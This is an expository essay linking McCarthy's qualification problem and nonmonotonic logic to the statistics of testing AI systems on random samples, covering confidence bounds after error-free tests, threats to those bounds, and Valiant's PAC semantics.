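# Whether accuracy on a random sample answers an unbounded space of commonsense exceptions

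## Everyday rules, their exceptions, and what it means to test for them

The qualification problem is that no one can list every condition that must hold for an everyday rule or action to work. Turning the key starts a car only if the battery is charged, the tank has fuel, the ignition works, the exhaust is clear, and many other conditions hold. The computer scientist John McCarthy described the problem in 1977, when he was trying to write common sense as logical sentences that a program could reason from.

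People who test AI systems face the same difficulty. They want to know whether a system will answer correctly in unusual situations, but they cannot list all of those situations. They can instead draw cases at random, count the mistakes, and estimate how often the system errs in general, without naming any exceptions. A good enough result on a random sample might therefore settle statistically what logicians struggled to settle by writing better rules. It is doubtful whether this works for exceptions that are very rare, exceptions whose probability nobody can agree on, or exceptions that an opponent picks.

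### The boat and the potato

McCarthy (1977), in *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*, discussed an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two. The puzzle doesn't explain how boats work, so a program needs that knowledge from elsewhere to solve it. The simplest rule would be that if a boat is at one shore, some things get in, the boat travels to another shore and the things get out, then they are at the other shore. This is too rigid to be true, since a rowboat that leaks or has no oars will not get anyone across. Adding conditions helps only until a critic asks for one more. McCarthy's critic wants to rule out a hawk dropping a cow turd onto the exhaust stack of a diesel boat, "or some other event that no-one has previously thought of". The hawk is a joke, but the quoted words describe a real problem, because nobody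 can list a condition that no one has thought of.

Three years later, McCarthy's *Circumscription* (1980) gave the rowboat example its usual form, in which the oars and rowlocks must be present, unbroken and fit each other. More conditions can be added until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and the list will still be incomplete. McCarthy also imagined an "inventive dunce" who hears the puzzle and suggests walking to a bridge half a mile upstream. If the puzzle's author rules out bridges, the dunce proposes a helicopter, and then a winged horse. Shown the standard solution, he objects that the boat might leak or lack oars, and then that a sea monster might swallow it. The puzzle's wording doesn't exclude any of this. McCarthy thought it would be cheating to add a sentence saying that nothing can go wrong with the boat, because people manage without such a sentence.

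The best-known example is a potato in the tailpipe, which stops a car from starting but which no driver checks for. The computer scientist Michael Thielscher, in *The Qualification Problem* (2001), credits the example to McCarthy and adds that checking would not help much, because the pipe could become clogged while the driver walks to the front door and sits down. If the absence of potatoes were an ordinary precondition, a careful agent would have to check it, along with every other precondition, before predicting that the car will start.

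In *A Statistical Solution to the Qualification Problem*, Tenenberg and Weber distinguish several difficulties in these examples. Writing a complete list of exceptions may be beyond human ability. If someone could write it, it may be too long to use. Even with a short, complete list, a driver sitting at the wheel has no guarantee that the fuel pump is intact. Matthew Ginsberg and David Smith pointed out in the 1980s that exceptions also have exceptions of their own. For example, a potato in one tailpipe need not stop a car that has two.

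The qualification problem, in Winslett's (1988) short form, is when it is reasonable to assume that an action will succeed. It is easy to confuse with two neighboring problems. The frame problem is how to state what an action leaves unchanged (starting a car does not repaint it). The ramification problem is how to derive an action's indirect effects. In Thielscher's *Causality and the Qualification Problem* (1996), for example, putting a potato into the tailpipe also clogs it.

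### Assuming that nothing is wrong

The driver concludes that the car will start, sees the potato, and takes the conclusion back. Classical logic does not allow this because it is monotonic, so a conclusion that follows from some facts still follows when more facts are added. From about 1980 logicians built nonmonotonic logics, which do allow it. One of their basic tools is the default rule, which a reasoner takes to hold unless something exceptional is the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Artificial Intelligence* gives the general form: in the presence of certain facts, and in the absence of certain others, conclude C. In the car example, the reasoner concludes that the car will start if someone turns the key and nothing the reasoner has accepted implies that it will not.

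Circumscription is McCarthy's own device for the same purpose. In the version of McCarthy (1984), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, each rule carries an escape clause built on a predicate *ab*, for "abnormal". His worked example concerns birds that fly. The same pattern for cars would be:

turns-key(x) ∧ ¬ab(x) → starts(x)

In words, if someone turns the key of x, and x is not abnormal in the relevant respect, then x starts. Separate sentences record the known abnormalities, such as that a dead battery or a potato makes a car abnormal. The reasoner then conjectures that nothing is abnormal unless the facts require it to be. If the facts include no battery trouble and no potato, the reasoner treats the car as normal and concludes that it starts. If the potato is then added to the facts, that conclusion no longer follows. A newly discovered exception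 requires one more sentence but no change to the old rule.

Minimizing abnormalities has a known defect. Suppose someone plans to push a potato into a car's tailpipe and then start the engine. The sensible prediction is that the potato goes in and the engine fails to start, which counts as one abnormality. But if the potato inexplicably fails to go in and the engine starts, that also counts as one abnormality, so minimizing abnormalities cannot decide between the two outcomes. Thielscher fixes this by taking causes into account, since the blocked tailpipe explains why the engine fails but nothing explains why the potato would not go in. Even so, Delgrande, Glimm and colleagues (2023), in *Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, still thought it arguable that nobody knows how to fully represent and reason with a simple sentence like "birds normally fly".

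It matters more to a tester that a default lets a reasoner assume that nothing is abnormal without specifying how often that assumption is false. McCarthy was explicit that some uses of the default that birds fly do not even require most birds to fly. If people follow the convention that a speaker mentions a bird's inability to fly whenever it is relevant, the convention works even in a conversation mostly about penguins, though inefficiently. "The meeting is on Wednesday unless we decide otherwise" is a policy and involves no probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a planner may reasonably ignore a possibility with a sizable probability if planning for it has no practical point. A default can therefore be reasonable even if it often fails.

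Defaults that are reasonable individually can also lead to false conclusions when combined, as Tenenberg and Weber show with the lottery paradox. It is reasonable to assume that any one ticket holder will not win, but assuming this about every ticket holder implies that nobody wins, and somebody does. Similarly, it is reasonable to assume each morning that the car will start, but all these assumptions together imply that the battery will never die and that replacing it in good time is pointless. Frequencies avoid this problem. If the car starts 95 percent of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that it starts twice in a row is about 90 percent, and three times in a row about 86 percent.

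McCarthy had considered probabilities and had reasons for not using them. He argued in *Circumscription* that no probability attaches to the whole situation with the cannibals, so it makes little sense to ask how probable a bridge is, given that situation. More importantly, he thought, people settle on the normal reading, with no bridge and no sea monster, before they consider such possibilities at all, and they usually don't set up the space of possibilities that probabilities would require. He was milder a few years later, writing that ordinary probabilities would be fine "if we had the numbers", but that circumscription works when nobody has them and needs no fixed space of all possibilities. A tester who draws cases from a definite pool does have such a space, because choosing the pool creates it.

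### What a tester does

Suppose a language model reads short descriptions of situations in which someone is about to try an everyday action, and must answer yes or no to whether the action will work. In one item, a woman gets into a car that ran well yesterday and turns the key. In another, she turns the key after the neighbor's children have spent the afternoon pushing potatoes into exhaust pipes. In a third, the car with the potato has a second tailpipe. The tester knows the right answer to every item, and the model answers 3,000 of them without a mistake.

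Those 3,000 items are the test set, and a test run like this one, in which the system makes no errors, is a clean pass. The tester draws the items from a sampling distribution, which assigns a probability to each case. The tester may define the distribution explicitly, for instance by storing two million descriptions and giving each the same chance of selection, or may leave it implicit, as when the items are whatever users happened to send in last month. Either way, the distribution determines how often potatoes come up. Thielscher borrows from a colleague, Erik Sandewall, the example of a neighborhood with a "tail pipe marauder", where a driver has to consider that someone may have put a potato in a parked car's tail pipe. A sampling distribution that describes that neighborhood gives potatoes far more weight than one that describes a quieter part of town, although exhaust pipes work the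 same way in both.

Draws are independent when the outcome of one has no influence on the others. If the tester rewords each of thirty situations a hundred times, the resulting 3,000 items are not independent, because a model that gets one wording of a situation right will probably get the other ninety-nine right too. The test then provides much closer to thirty items' worth of evidence than 3,000.

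The error rate is the share of cases that the system gets wrong, and the phrase covers two quantities. One is the observed rate on the test set, here zero out of 3,000. The other is the average error, the probability that the system errs on a new case from the sampling distribution. If D is that distribution, f(x) the model's answer to case x and y(x) the correct answer, then

average error = P(f(x) ≠ y(x)), with x drawn from D.

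The tester observes only the error rate on the sample and wants to know the error rate on the distribution from which the sample was drawn. A sampling guarantee connects the two by putting an upper bound on the second at a stated confidence level. If a system makes no errors on 3,000 independent items, the bound is about one in a thousand at 95 percent confidence.

An exception is also different from an error. An exception is a situation in which a default rule gives the wrong answer, so the potato is an exception to the rule about keys whatever the model answers. The model makes an error only if its answer fails to account for the potato, or accounts for the potato but not the second tailpipe.

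### Three problems under one name

"Solving the qualification problem" can mean at least three things, and a clean pass bears on them very unequally.

McCarthy wanted to know how to state a rule without listing its exceptions. Default rules and the *ab* predicate are attempts to do this. This problem seems remote from a language model, which contains no sentence about boats that someone could edit. But McCarthy held that it is often useful to describe a program as believing certain sentences even if it does not work by manipulating them, and that successful programs, described this way, jump to conclusions just as people do. Even so, a tester can measure how often the model is right about boats without first writing down what it believes about them.

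A second concern is how an agent should act on a rule it knows to be incomplete, and what it should do when the action fails. Thielscher holds that a reasoning agent needs a solution to the qualification problem both to make useful predictions and to explain and recover from surprises. His earlier paper calls a failure "miraculous" if it remains unexplained after the agent has allowed for every abnormal cause it can think of. The 3,000 items provide no evidence about any of this, because each item ends with the prediction and the model never has to respond to a car that should have started but did not.

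The last of the three questions is what evidence a tester could have that a system handles exceptions, including those that neither the tester nor the system's makers have thought of. This question applies to a program that reasons with *ab* as much as to a language model, since an elegant formalism may still contain the wrong facts. It is also the only one of the three to which counting errors is obviously relevant. A sampling guarantee might answer the qualification problem in this evidential sense without answering the questions of representation and recovery.

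### The argument from sampling

Tenenberg and Weber, both at the University of Rochester, made an early argument that accuracy on a random sample can answer an unbounded space of exceptions. They proposed replacing the default that a car starts when someone turns the key with a frequency, such as 95 to 97 percent of the time. When the agent learns more, it uses the frequency for the narrower class of cases, unless that frequency is too vague to be useful. In their illustrations, a car that starts 95 percent of the time starts 70 percent of the time in cold weather, and 90 percent in cold weather with extra-strength antifreeze. With a potato in the tailpipe, the figure falls to between 0 and 10 percent, and with a potato and twin exhausts it rises to between 80 and 90 percent. Exceptions to exceptions need no special treatment, because each is a narrower class.

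The important step concerns what the overall frequency already contains. By the ordinary rule for splitting up a probability,

P(starts | key) = P(starts | key, potato) × P(potato | key) + P(starts | key, no potato) × P(no potato | key).

Counting how often a car starts already accounts for potatoes in the tailpipe, in proportion to how often they occur, even if the person counting has never thought of them. The same is true of every other obstacle. If the car starts 95 percent of the time, then all the situations that would prevent it from starting, whether or not anyone has thought of them, make up the other 5 percent. "This is how we solve the qualification problem," they concluded.

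Tenenberg and Weber's frequencies are about cars failing to start, but the same step works when a tester counts a model's wrong answers. The total includes errors on exceptions that nobody listed. But they assume that the agent has already gathered its statistics, while a tester must infer the error rate from a finite sample. Leslie Valiant's PAC semantics, which counts a rule as true when it holds with high probability on a distribution, is a related idea.

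For the tester in the running example, the argument is this:

1. There is a distribution D that describes the cases the system will meet in use, exceptions among them.
2. The tester draws the test items independently from D and grades the answers correctly.
3. If the system then makes no error on a large enough number of items, the tester may conclude, at a stated confidence, that its average error on D is below a small bound.
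4. Average error on D includes every error on an exception, weighted by the probability of that exception, whether or not anyone has thought of it.
5. A system whose average error on D is small enough handles exceptions well enough.
6. Therefore a clean pass on enough items gives the tester good grounds to believe that the system handles exceptions well enough, although nobody has listed them.

Premises 3 and 4 are mathematics, so a critic who grants the first two has to grant these as well. Premise 2 can be met with enough care and money, at least where a tester can draw from D. McCarthy's doubts about probability count against premise 1, since he denied that the situation at the river has a probability. The inventive dunce also challenges premise 1, because he looks for the case that will sink the boat instead of drawing cases from a distribution. Premise 5 is a judgment about what "well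 enough" means, and it could be right for a model that gives advice about cars but wrong for one that controls them.

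## What a clean pass proves

The third premise of the sampling argument is that a tester who sees no errors on enough items may conclude that the average error is small. The proof is short. Let p be the system's average error on the sampling distribution D. The system gets one random item right with probability 1 − p, so it gets n independent items right with probability

P(clean pass) = (1 − p)^n.

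A system that errs on one case in ten has about a 35 percent chance of passing a test of 10 items, and about one chance in 38,000 of passing a test of 100. The tester does not know p, but can work out which values of p would make a clean pass very unlikely. Testers usually draw the line at 5 percent. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If the true error rate were any higher than this, the system would have had less than a 5 percent chance of passing, so the tester can state with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher. Except in very short tests, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same mathematics to safety tests of AI models and credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand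 with formalizing it in 1983.

| Items, all answered correctly | Highest error rate at 95% confidence | Errors a day at that rate, with a million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 1 |

So the model that answered 3,000 questions about everyday actions without a mistake could still make 1,000 mistakes a day if people used it a million times a day. It might make none, since the bound is an upper limit. Making the bound ten times tighter takes ten times as many items. Raising the confidence to 99 percent takes far fewer extra items, because the 3 in the rule of three only rises to 4.6. With 3,000 clean items, the bound is then 0.15 percent.

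You can't calculate any of this from a score alone. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), which includes an audit of AI developers' published results, points out that a reported 0 percent establishes that there were no errors only if the developer also gives the number of trials and the rounding rule. One error in 3,000 is 0.03 percent, which many tables would round to zero.

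### When the system makes some errors

A single error in 3,000 items raises the bound from 0.10 to 0.16 percent, by the same kind of calculation with the exact probabilities for one error. A simpler formula that works for any number of errors is Hoeffding's inequality. If p̂ is the error rate that the tester observes, then at confidence 1 − δ

p ≤ p̂ + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

For 3,000 items and 95 percent confidence, Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin of 2.2 percentage points to the observed error rate. If a system makes 30 errors, a rate of 1 percent, its average error is at most 3.2 percent. The inequality also holds when graders give partial credit, as long as every score lies between 0 and 1. But the bound is loose when errors are rare, because it allows for as much random variation as if the system were wrong half the time. The exact calculation for 30 errors gives a bound of about 1.4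 percent. For a clean pass, the exact bound is 0.1 percent, while Hoeffding's is 2.2 percent and would take about 1.5 million clean items to reach 0.1 percent.

Language-model testers have often used a third method, or none. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, complained that error bars were still noticeably absent from question-and-answer tests. He recommended an interval of about two standard errors on each side of the score. For right-or-wrong answers, the textbook standard error is √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n ), where p̂ is the observed error rate and n is the number of questions. This works well for a model that gets 65 percent of 5,000 questions right. But after a clean pass, p̂ is zero and so is the standard error, as if the tester knew the error rate exactly.

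In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that textbook confidence intervals, which rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), are unreliable for small tests. They simulated thousands of small tests of imaginary models whose true accuracy they knew. With 100 questions, the 95 percent intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5 percent of the time. One of their real examples is a test of tool use with 20 questions. If a model answers all 20 correctly, the exact formula still allows an error rate of up to 14 percent, while the textbook interval has zero width.

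### What the 95 percent refers to

The 95 percent describes the testing procedure. If many testers each drew a fresh random sample and calculated a bound from their own results, at least 95 percent of them would get a true bound. Once a tester has a particular result, the bound is either true or false, as Kalra and Paddock explain in a footnote to *Driving to Safety*, their 2016 report on self-driving cars.

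The 95 percent figure describes how reliably the procedure gives true bounds, not the chance that this system's error rate is below its bound. Suppose a company tests 1,000 systems on 3,000 items each, and every system errs on 0.2 percent of cases. Each has about a 0.25 percent chance of a clean pass, so two or three will probably pass. The bound of 0.1 percent is false for every system that passes. The procedure still meets its 95 percent guarantee, because it gives a false bound for far fewer than 5 percent of the systems tested.

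The bound also applies only to the model's average error over D, so it doesn't give the probability that the model is right about any particular situation. A model could always be right about potatoes and always wrong about second tailpipes. The errors the bound allows could all fall on exceptions.

### Why the tester needs no list

The derivation doesn't depend on how many possible cases there are. Suppose thirty yes-or-no conditions affect whether a car starts. Testing every combination would take more than a billion items, and with sixty conditions it would take more than a billion billion. A tester who samples needs 3,000 clean items for a bound of 0.1 percent with thirty conditions or sixty, and would need no more if there were infinitely many possible cases.

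The tester does not have to name any exceptions either, since the average error already includes those that nobody has thought of. Thinking of one more condition, as McCarthy's critic always can, does not change how often that condition occurs in D, so it changes neither the model's average error nor the tester's bound on it.

The strength of testing on a random sample is that it lets a tester estimate how much harm exceptions do on average without knowing what they are. Logicians had to anticipate exceptions in some form, if only by leaving a place for them in the rule.

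### What can break the guarantee

The 3/n bound requires independent items, an unchanging system, a test set that has not influenced the system, and correct grading. If any of these conditions fails, the real bound can be many times worse. Whether D matches the cases that arise in use is a separate question.

Test items often come in groups, so they aren't fully independent. Miller looked at DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error was 0.44 points if he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 if he allowed for the grouping. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of items, so the test was about as informative as 1,000 independent questions.

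Survey statisticians have a formula for this loss. If each group has m items, and ρ measures how strongly results within a group go together (0 for not at all, 1 for completely), the variance of the average score rises by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Dividing the number of items by this factor gives roughly the equivalent number of independent items. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested the formula on real benchmarks. In one set of math problems, many were variants of the same template, and ρ was about 0.74 for the model tested. Drawing 100 problems from 10 templates instead of 100 templates raised the standard deviation of the score from 2.7 to 9.2 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only 51 percent of the time.

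If ρ is 0.74, 3,000 items made by rewording 30 situations are equivalent to about 40 independent items, and a clean pass gives a bound of about 7 percent instead of 0.1 percent. But ρ can be much lower. Qiu found a typical value of only about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same code repository, which would make the 3,000 items equivalent to roughly 640 independent ones and the bound about 0.5 percent. A clean pass can't be used to estimate ρ, because every group has the same perfect score. Without outside evidence, it is safest to count only the 30 situations, which gives a bound of 9.5 percent. The same problem arises with repeated attempts at one task, which *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* warns against counting as independent trials.

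The system must also stay the same. Its answers can vary randomly as long as the randomness does not change, because p then averages over the model's runs as well as over cases. According to *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), which proposes a method for testing business AI agents, language models vary from run to run even at the setting meant to remove randomness, partly because of rounding in the hardware's arithmetic. The method therefore counts a case as passed only if the agent succeeds on every one of several runs.

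Updating the model is more serious. If the developer corrects a mistake after 2,000 items and the new version passes the remaining 1,000, only those 1,000 are evidence about the new version, and the bound is 0.3 percent. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that a change meant as an improvement can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much less reliable a bad fix could make the program. They saw no way to become confident in a fix except to run the software for a long time afterwards without a failure caused by it.

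If 2,700 of the 3,000 test items were in the model's training data, the model may have memorized the answers, and the tester should rely only on the other 300, which gives a bound of 1 percent on the error rate. Choosing which result to report can also make a clean pass misleading. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, each with an error rate of 0.1 percent, and tests each on its own 3,000 items. Each version has a 5 percent chance of passing without an error, but there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will. If the developer planned from the start to test 20 versions and choose the best, dividing the 5 percent by 20 corrects for this and doubles the bound to 0.2 percent.

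Persistence has a similar effect, because a tester who keeps drawing items until the model gets 3,000 right in a row will eventually succeed with any model that is sometimes right. With an error rate of 0.1 percent, this takes about 19,000 items on average. The tester has to fix the length of the test in advance and count every error, including those before the successful run.

Finally, a test measures how often the model disagrees with the answer key, which may be wrong. If the key is wrong on 1 percent of cases and the model has learned the same mistakes, its real error rate after 3,000 clean items could be as high as 1.1 percent. A grader who overlooks half of the model's errors doubles the bound to 0.2 percent, and one who overlooks nine in ten raises it to 1 percent. Even careful graders can disagree about what counts as an error, and Kaur notes that a stricter scoring rule gives a higher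 error rate for the same model. Grading mistakes matter for everyday exceptions because odd situations are probably the hardest to grade, and someone who has never thought about twin exhausts, for example, may mark the wrong answer as right.

### Adding what the tester already believes

Most people who hear "95 percent confidence" want to know how likely the system is to be good. Bayesian statistics can give that probability, but it requires a prior, a distribution describing what the tester believed about p before the test.

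The simplest prior treats every error rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. After n clean items, the tester's beliefs about p have the density (n + 1)(1 − p)^n. This places 95 percent of the probability below

1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)),

which is almost identical to the earlier bound. The probability that the next item is an error is 1/(n + 2), or one in 3,002 after 3,000 clean items. Bowyer and colleagues recommend this approach for small tests, and found that its intervals contained the true accuracy about as often as they should.

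The close agreement between the two methods depends on that prior. Suppose instead that models come in two kinds, good ones that err on 0.01 percent of cases and bad ones that err on 0.2 percent. A good model has a 74 percent chance of passing all 3,000 items, and a bad one has a 0.25 percent chance. After the same clean pass, a model has about a 0.3 percent chance of being bad if the two kinds are equally common, and about a 25 percent chance if 99 models in 100 are bad.

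A short test barely changes anyone's mind about rare errors. Kaur compares two possible error rates for a model, 0.1 percent and 0.05 percent. A clean pass on 520 items multiplies the odds of the higher rate by only 0.77, so a tester who started out thinking the two equally likely would still give the higher rate a probability of about 43 percent.

Littlewood and Strigini applied the Bayesian method to software that has run for some time without failing. With a prior meant to represent ignorance, they found a 50:50 chance that the software would run for the same length of time again before its first failure. The uniform prior gives nearly the same result for test items. After 3,000 correct answers, the chance that the next 3,000 are all correct is about one half. Littlewood and Strigini admitted that their prior was rather unrealistic, so they also asked what an observer would have to believe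 beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that the software has an even chance of lasting a million hours. One prior that allows this already gives the software a 45.8 percent chance of lasting that long. The 1,000 hours of testing raise the figure by only about four percentage points.

### Very high reliability

These calculations led several researchers to conclude that testing alone cannot establish the reliability that some systems need. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Using the zero-error formula, Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that they do no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

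That is the most favorable case, because it assumes that nobody dies. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Having an 80 percent chance of showing that the cars are 20 percent safer than human drivers would take 11 billion miles and about 500 years. Crashes are much more common than deaths, so showing that the cars match the human crash rate would take 1.6 million crash-free miles, which the same fleet could drive in about a month. A bigger fleet would shorten all these times. 10,000 cars could drive the 275 million miles in less than seven weeks, though a significant software update would restart the count.

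Aircraft software has to meet a far stricter standard. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, a single copy would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for a failure would still be 114 years. By the rule of three, testers would need about three times as long without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that the system met the standard.

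One proposal for avoiding this was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails independently on one run in a million, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But Butler and Finelli argued that testing could not establish independence, because failures that coincide so rarely would take just as long to observe. Knight and Leveson were able to measure coincident failures when they ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

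Butler and Finelli were less pessimistic about systems that rarely receive inputs in use but that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a day in use and testers can try one every tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure falls from more than a million years to 1.32 years. A flight-control computer doesn't benefit, because it already takes ten or more inputs every second. A language model that answers questions benefits more, because testers can send it questions much faster than one person would and can run many copies at once.

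Running such a model on three million items may be feasible, but grading the answers is harder. A person who spent one minute on each answer would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. Butler and Finelli wrote that software testers must also determine whether each output is correct, and that this often takes far longer than producing it.

Finding and fixing faults does not get around the problem either. Littlewood and Strigini examined failure records from a command and control system that its developers were repairing as they tested it. After the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and by the 130th it was 70 times that estimate. Common faults tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini also cite a study of some large software systems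 in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A test of practical length would be very unlikely to reveal any particular one of them.

Littlewood and Strigini report that guidelines for the British nuclear industry did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in every 10,000 times it was needed. By the rule of three, it takes about 30,000 independent trials without a failure to support even that figure. The certification guidelines for civil aircraft at the time set no numerical limit on software errors, on the grounds that no available method could estimate them with enough confidence. They relied on good engineering practice instead.

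## The case that truth on a distribution is enough

The fifth premise of the sampling argument is that a small enough average error amounts to handling exceptions well enough. This is most plausible for everyday knowledge, such as a rule about starting cars. Nobody expects such a rule to meet the standard required of a flight computer, which no test can confirm. Leslie Valiant, the Harvard computer scientist who founded the mathematical theory of learning from random examples, has defended something close to this premise since the 1990s. He proposed judging a commonsense rule by how often it holds in the world where someone uses it, not by whether it holds in every conceivable situation.

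### What it means for a rule to hold

McCarthy and Patrick Hayes (1969) defined a situation as the complete state of the world, and a general rule had to hold in all situations. On that reading, one car with a potato in its tailpipe makes "turning the key starts the car" false. In *A Neuroidal Architecture for Cognitive Computation*, Valiant (1998) objected that such a broad claim is hard to weaken by degrees and that its terms may have no authoritative definition. For example, it may be unclear whether a car has started if the engine catches and then dies. His alternative, PAC semantics, makes a smaller claim about cases drawn at random from the world as a particular system perceives it. If someone turns the key in such a case, the car starts with a certain probability.

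Juba (2012), in *Learning implicitly in reasoning in PAC-Semantics*, gives the definition in its usual form. A statement R is (1 − ε)-valid on a distribution D if

P(R(x) is true) ≥ 1 − ε, with x drawn from D.

The rule about keys is 0.95-valid if it fails in at most 5 percent of cases. If ε is zero, the rule is "perfectly valid", but it need not be true in every situation, because failures in situations with probability zero don't count. In a town where nobody ever puts potatoes in tailpipes, ignoring potatoes doesn't make the rule any less valid.

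The definition fits the tester's problem. Let R be the statement that the model answers case x correctly. R is then (1 − ε)-valid whenever the model's average error is at most ε, and 3,000 items answered without error show, at 95 percent confidence, that R is 0.999-valid. Ge and Juba (2026), in *Query-Driven Learning for Lifted Reasoning*, prove the same thing for logical rules. A fixed rule that holds on (1/ε) ln(1/δ) complete random examples is (1 − ε)-valid at confidence 1 − δ. At 95 percent confidence, this is again the rule of three. In "probably approximately correct", "probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to ε. Michael (2014), in *Simultaneous Learning and Prediction*, explains "probably" as allowing for the small chance that a learner's experiences were not typical of its environment.

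The probability is over whole situations, not the individual things in them. In Ge and Juba's example, the rule that all squirrels are grey is 0.9-valid if at least 90 percent of situations contain no squirrel of another color. Suppose every situation is a forest with 1,000 squirrels, and each squirrel has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of not being grey. Then 99.9 percent of squirrels are grey, but only about 37 percent of forests have no exceptions, so the rule is about 0.37-valid.

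If-then rules also need care, because logicians count "if P then Q" as true whenever P is false. If one car in 10,000 has a potato in its tailpipe, the rule "if there is a potato in the tailpipe, the car starts" is at least 0.9999-valid, even if no such car ever starts. Valiant's 1998 wording avoids this because it counts only the cases in which P holds. In *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models*, Valiant (2026) also requires a learned rule to be roughly equivalent to what it predicts, so it has to be right about which cars will start and which will not.

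### Tweety

In the standard exercise in nonmonotonic logic, a reasoner who knows only that Tweety is a bird should conclude that Tweety flies, then drop that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Circumscription and similar methods do this by applying one general policy to everything the reasoner doesn't know. Valiant thought the need for a general policy caused their difficulties. A system that learns can find out separately, for each kind of missing information, what usually goes with it.

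His system consists of gates that output 1 or 0. The penguin gate outputs 1 when the system has identified a penguin. It outputs 0 when the system has identified something else, and also when the system can't tell. A 0 therefore means "not a penguin, or undetermined". The system also has this rule:

bird = 1 and penguin = 0 ⇒ flies = 1

Suppose the rule has agreed with most of the system's past cases. Many of those cases involved a bird with no information about whether it was a penguin, and most of those birds flew. If Tweety is a bird of unknown kind, the penguin gate is at 0 and the system concludes that Tweety flies. It has the same grounds for this as for any other prediction, which is that the rule has worked in cases that looked like this one. If later input identifies Tweety as a penguin, the gate switches to 1 and the rule no longer applies. The circuit needs no special mechanism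 for retracting conclusions, since different inputs produce a different output.

For Valiant, a default is a rule with "undetermined" among its conditions, and its record, or the record of the rules it follows from, justifies it. The driver's assumption about the tailpipe is justified in the same way, because drivers rarely know anything about the state of their tailpipes and their cars nearly always start.

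This account also gives a statistical basis to McCarthy's remark about conversation. If people mention that a bird can't fly whenever it matters, their silence is evidence that the bird flies, and a system that learns from their conversations can learn this without anyone stating the convention. But the default is reliable only where people follow that convention. A zookeeper's feeding log might never mention that the birds in enclosure 4 are penguins, because everyone at the zoo knows it. A system that learned its defaults from ordinary conversation would conclude that those birds fly. The sampling distribution therefore includes what people leave unsaid as well as how common penguins are.

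### Contexts and conflicts

Valiant handles rules that hold only in some circumstances by adding those circumstances as a condition. If Q implies R only when P is true, the system learns the rule "P and Q imply R", and the rule's accuracy is its accuracy on the cases where P is true. Turning the key is nearly always enough to start a car on a quiet street, but not on a street with a tail pipe marauder. A system can learn a rule for each street, but only if it can recognize which kind of street it is on. Valiant also admits that learning every concept in the context of every other concept would take too much computation unless something limits which combinations the system learns.

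The system handles contradictory rules similarly. Suppose one rule says that a car starts when someone turns the key, and another says that a car with a potato in its tailpipe does not start. They conflict only when someone turns the key of a car with a potato in its tailpipe, which is rare. After enough of these cases, the system learns that such cars reliably fail to start and narrows the first rule to exclude them. This works for both learned and programmed rules, since Valiant treats a programmed rule as a working hypothesis that the system can refine or discard as evidence comes in. However, it repairs rules only for exceptions that the system has encountered often enough to detect.

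A large system has conflicts all the time. If it has 100,000 concepts and each is right on 99 percent of inputs, about 1,000 of them will be wrong on a typical input, and the system may classify one animal as both a horse and a dog. Valiant's remedy is for the system to learn, for each concept, which other concepts override it. For example, concept 7 might prevail only if

x₇ − x₂ − x₅ − x₈ ≥ 1,

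where each x is 1 if the system has detected that concept and 0 otherwise. The condition holds only if the system detects concept 7 and none of the other three. Because every concept has its own list, this is more flexible than ranking all concepts by a single measure of strength.

Michael connects this kind of overriding to the qualification problem directly. He argues that a rule doesn't have to contain all its own qualifications, because other rules and observations can block it during reasoning. A high fever in winter suggests flu, for instance, but a high fever near a swamp suggests malaria, and a system can give the second rule priority. Chest pain suggests a heart attack unless a test has come back negative. In his framework, the rules that run first fill in the missing value, and later rules cannot change it. Three rules in this order would cover the cars in the tester's items:

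1. If someone turns the key and there is a potato in one tailpipe but the car has a second, it starts.
2. If there is a potato in a tailpipe, the car does not start.
3. If someone turns the key, the car starts.

The second and third rules are false on their own, but in this order the three give the right answer for every car in the examples. A system can learn the order along with the rules, and a rule that lacks the information it needs can abstain. The list doesn't cover a dead battery, but under PAC semantics it doesn't have to be complete. The cases that the rules get wrong contribute to ε, and the rules are good enough if ε is small.

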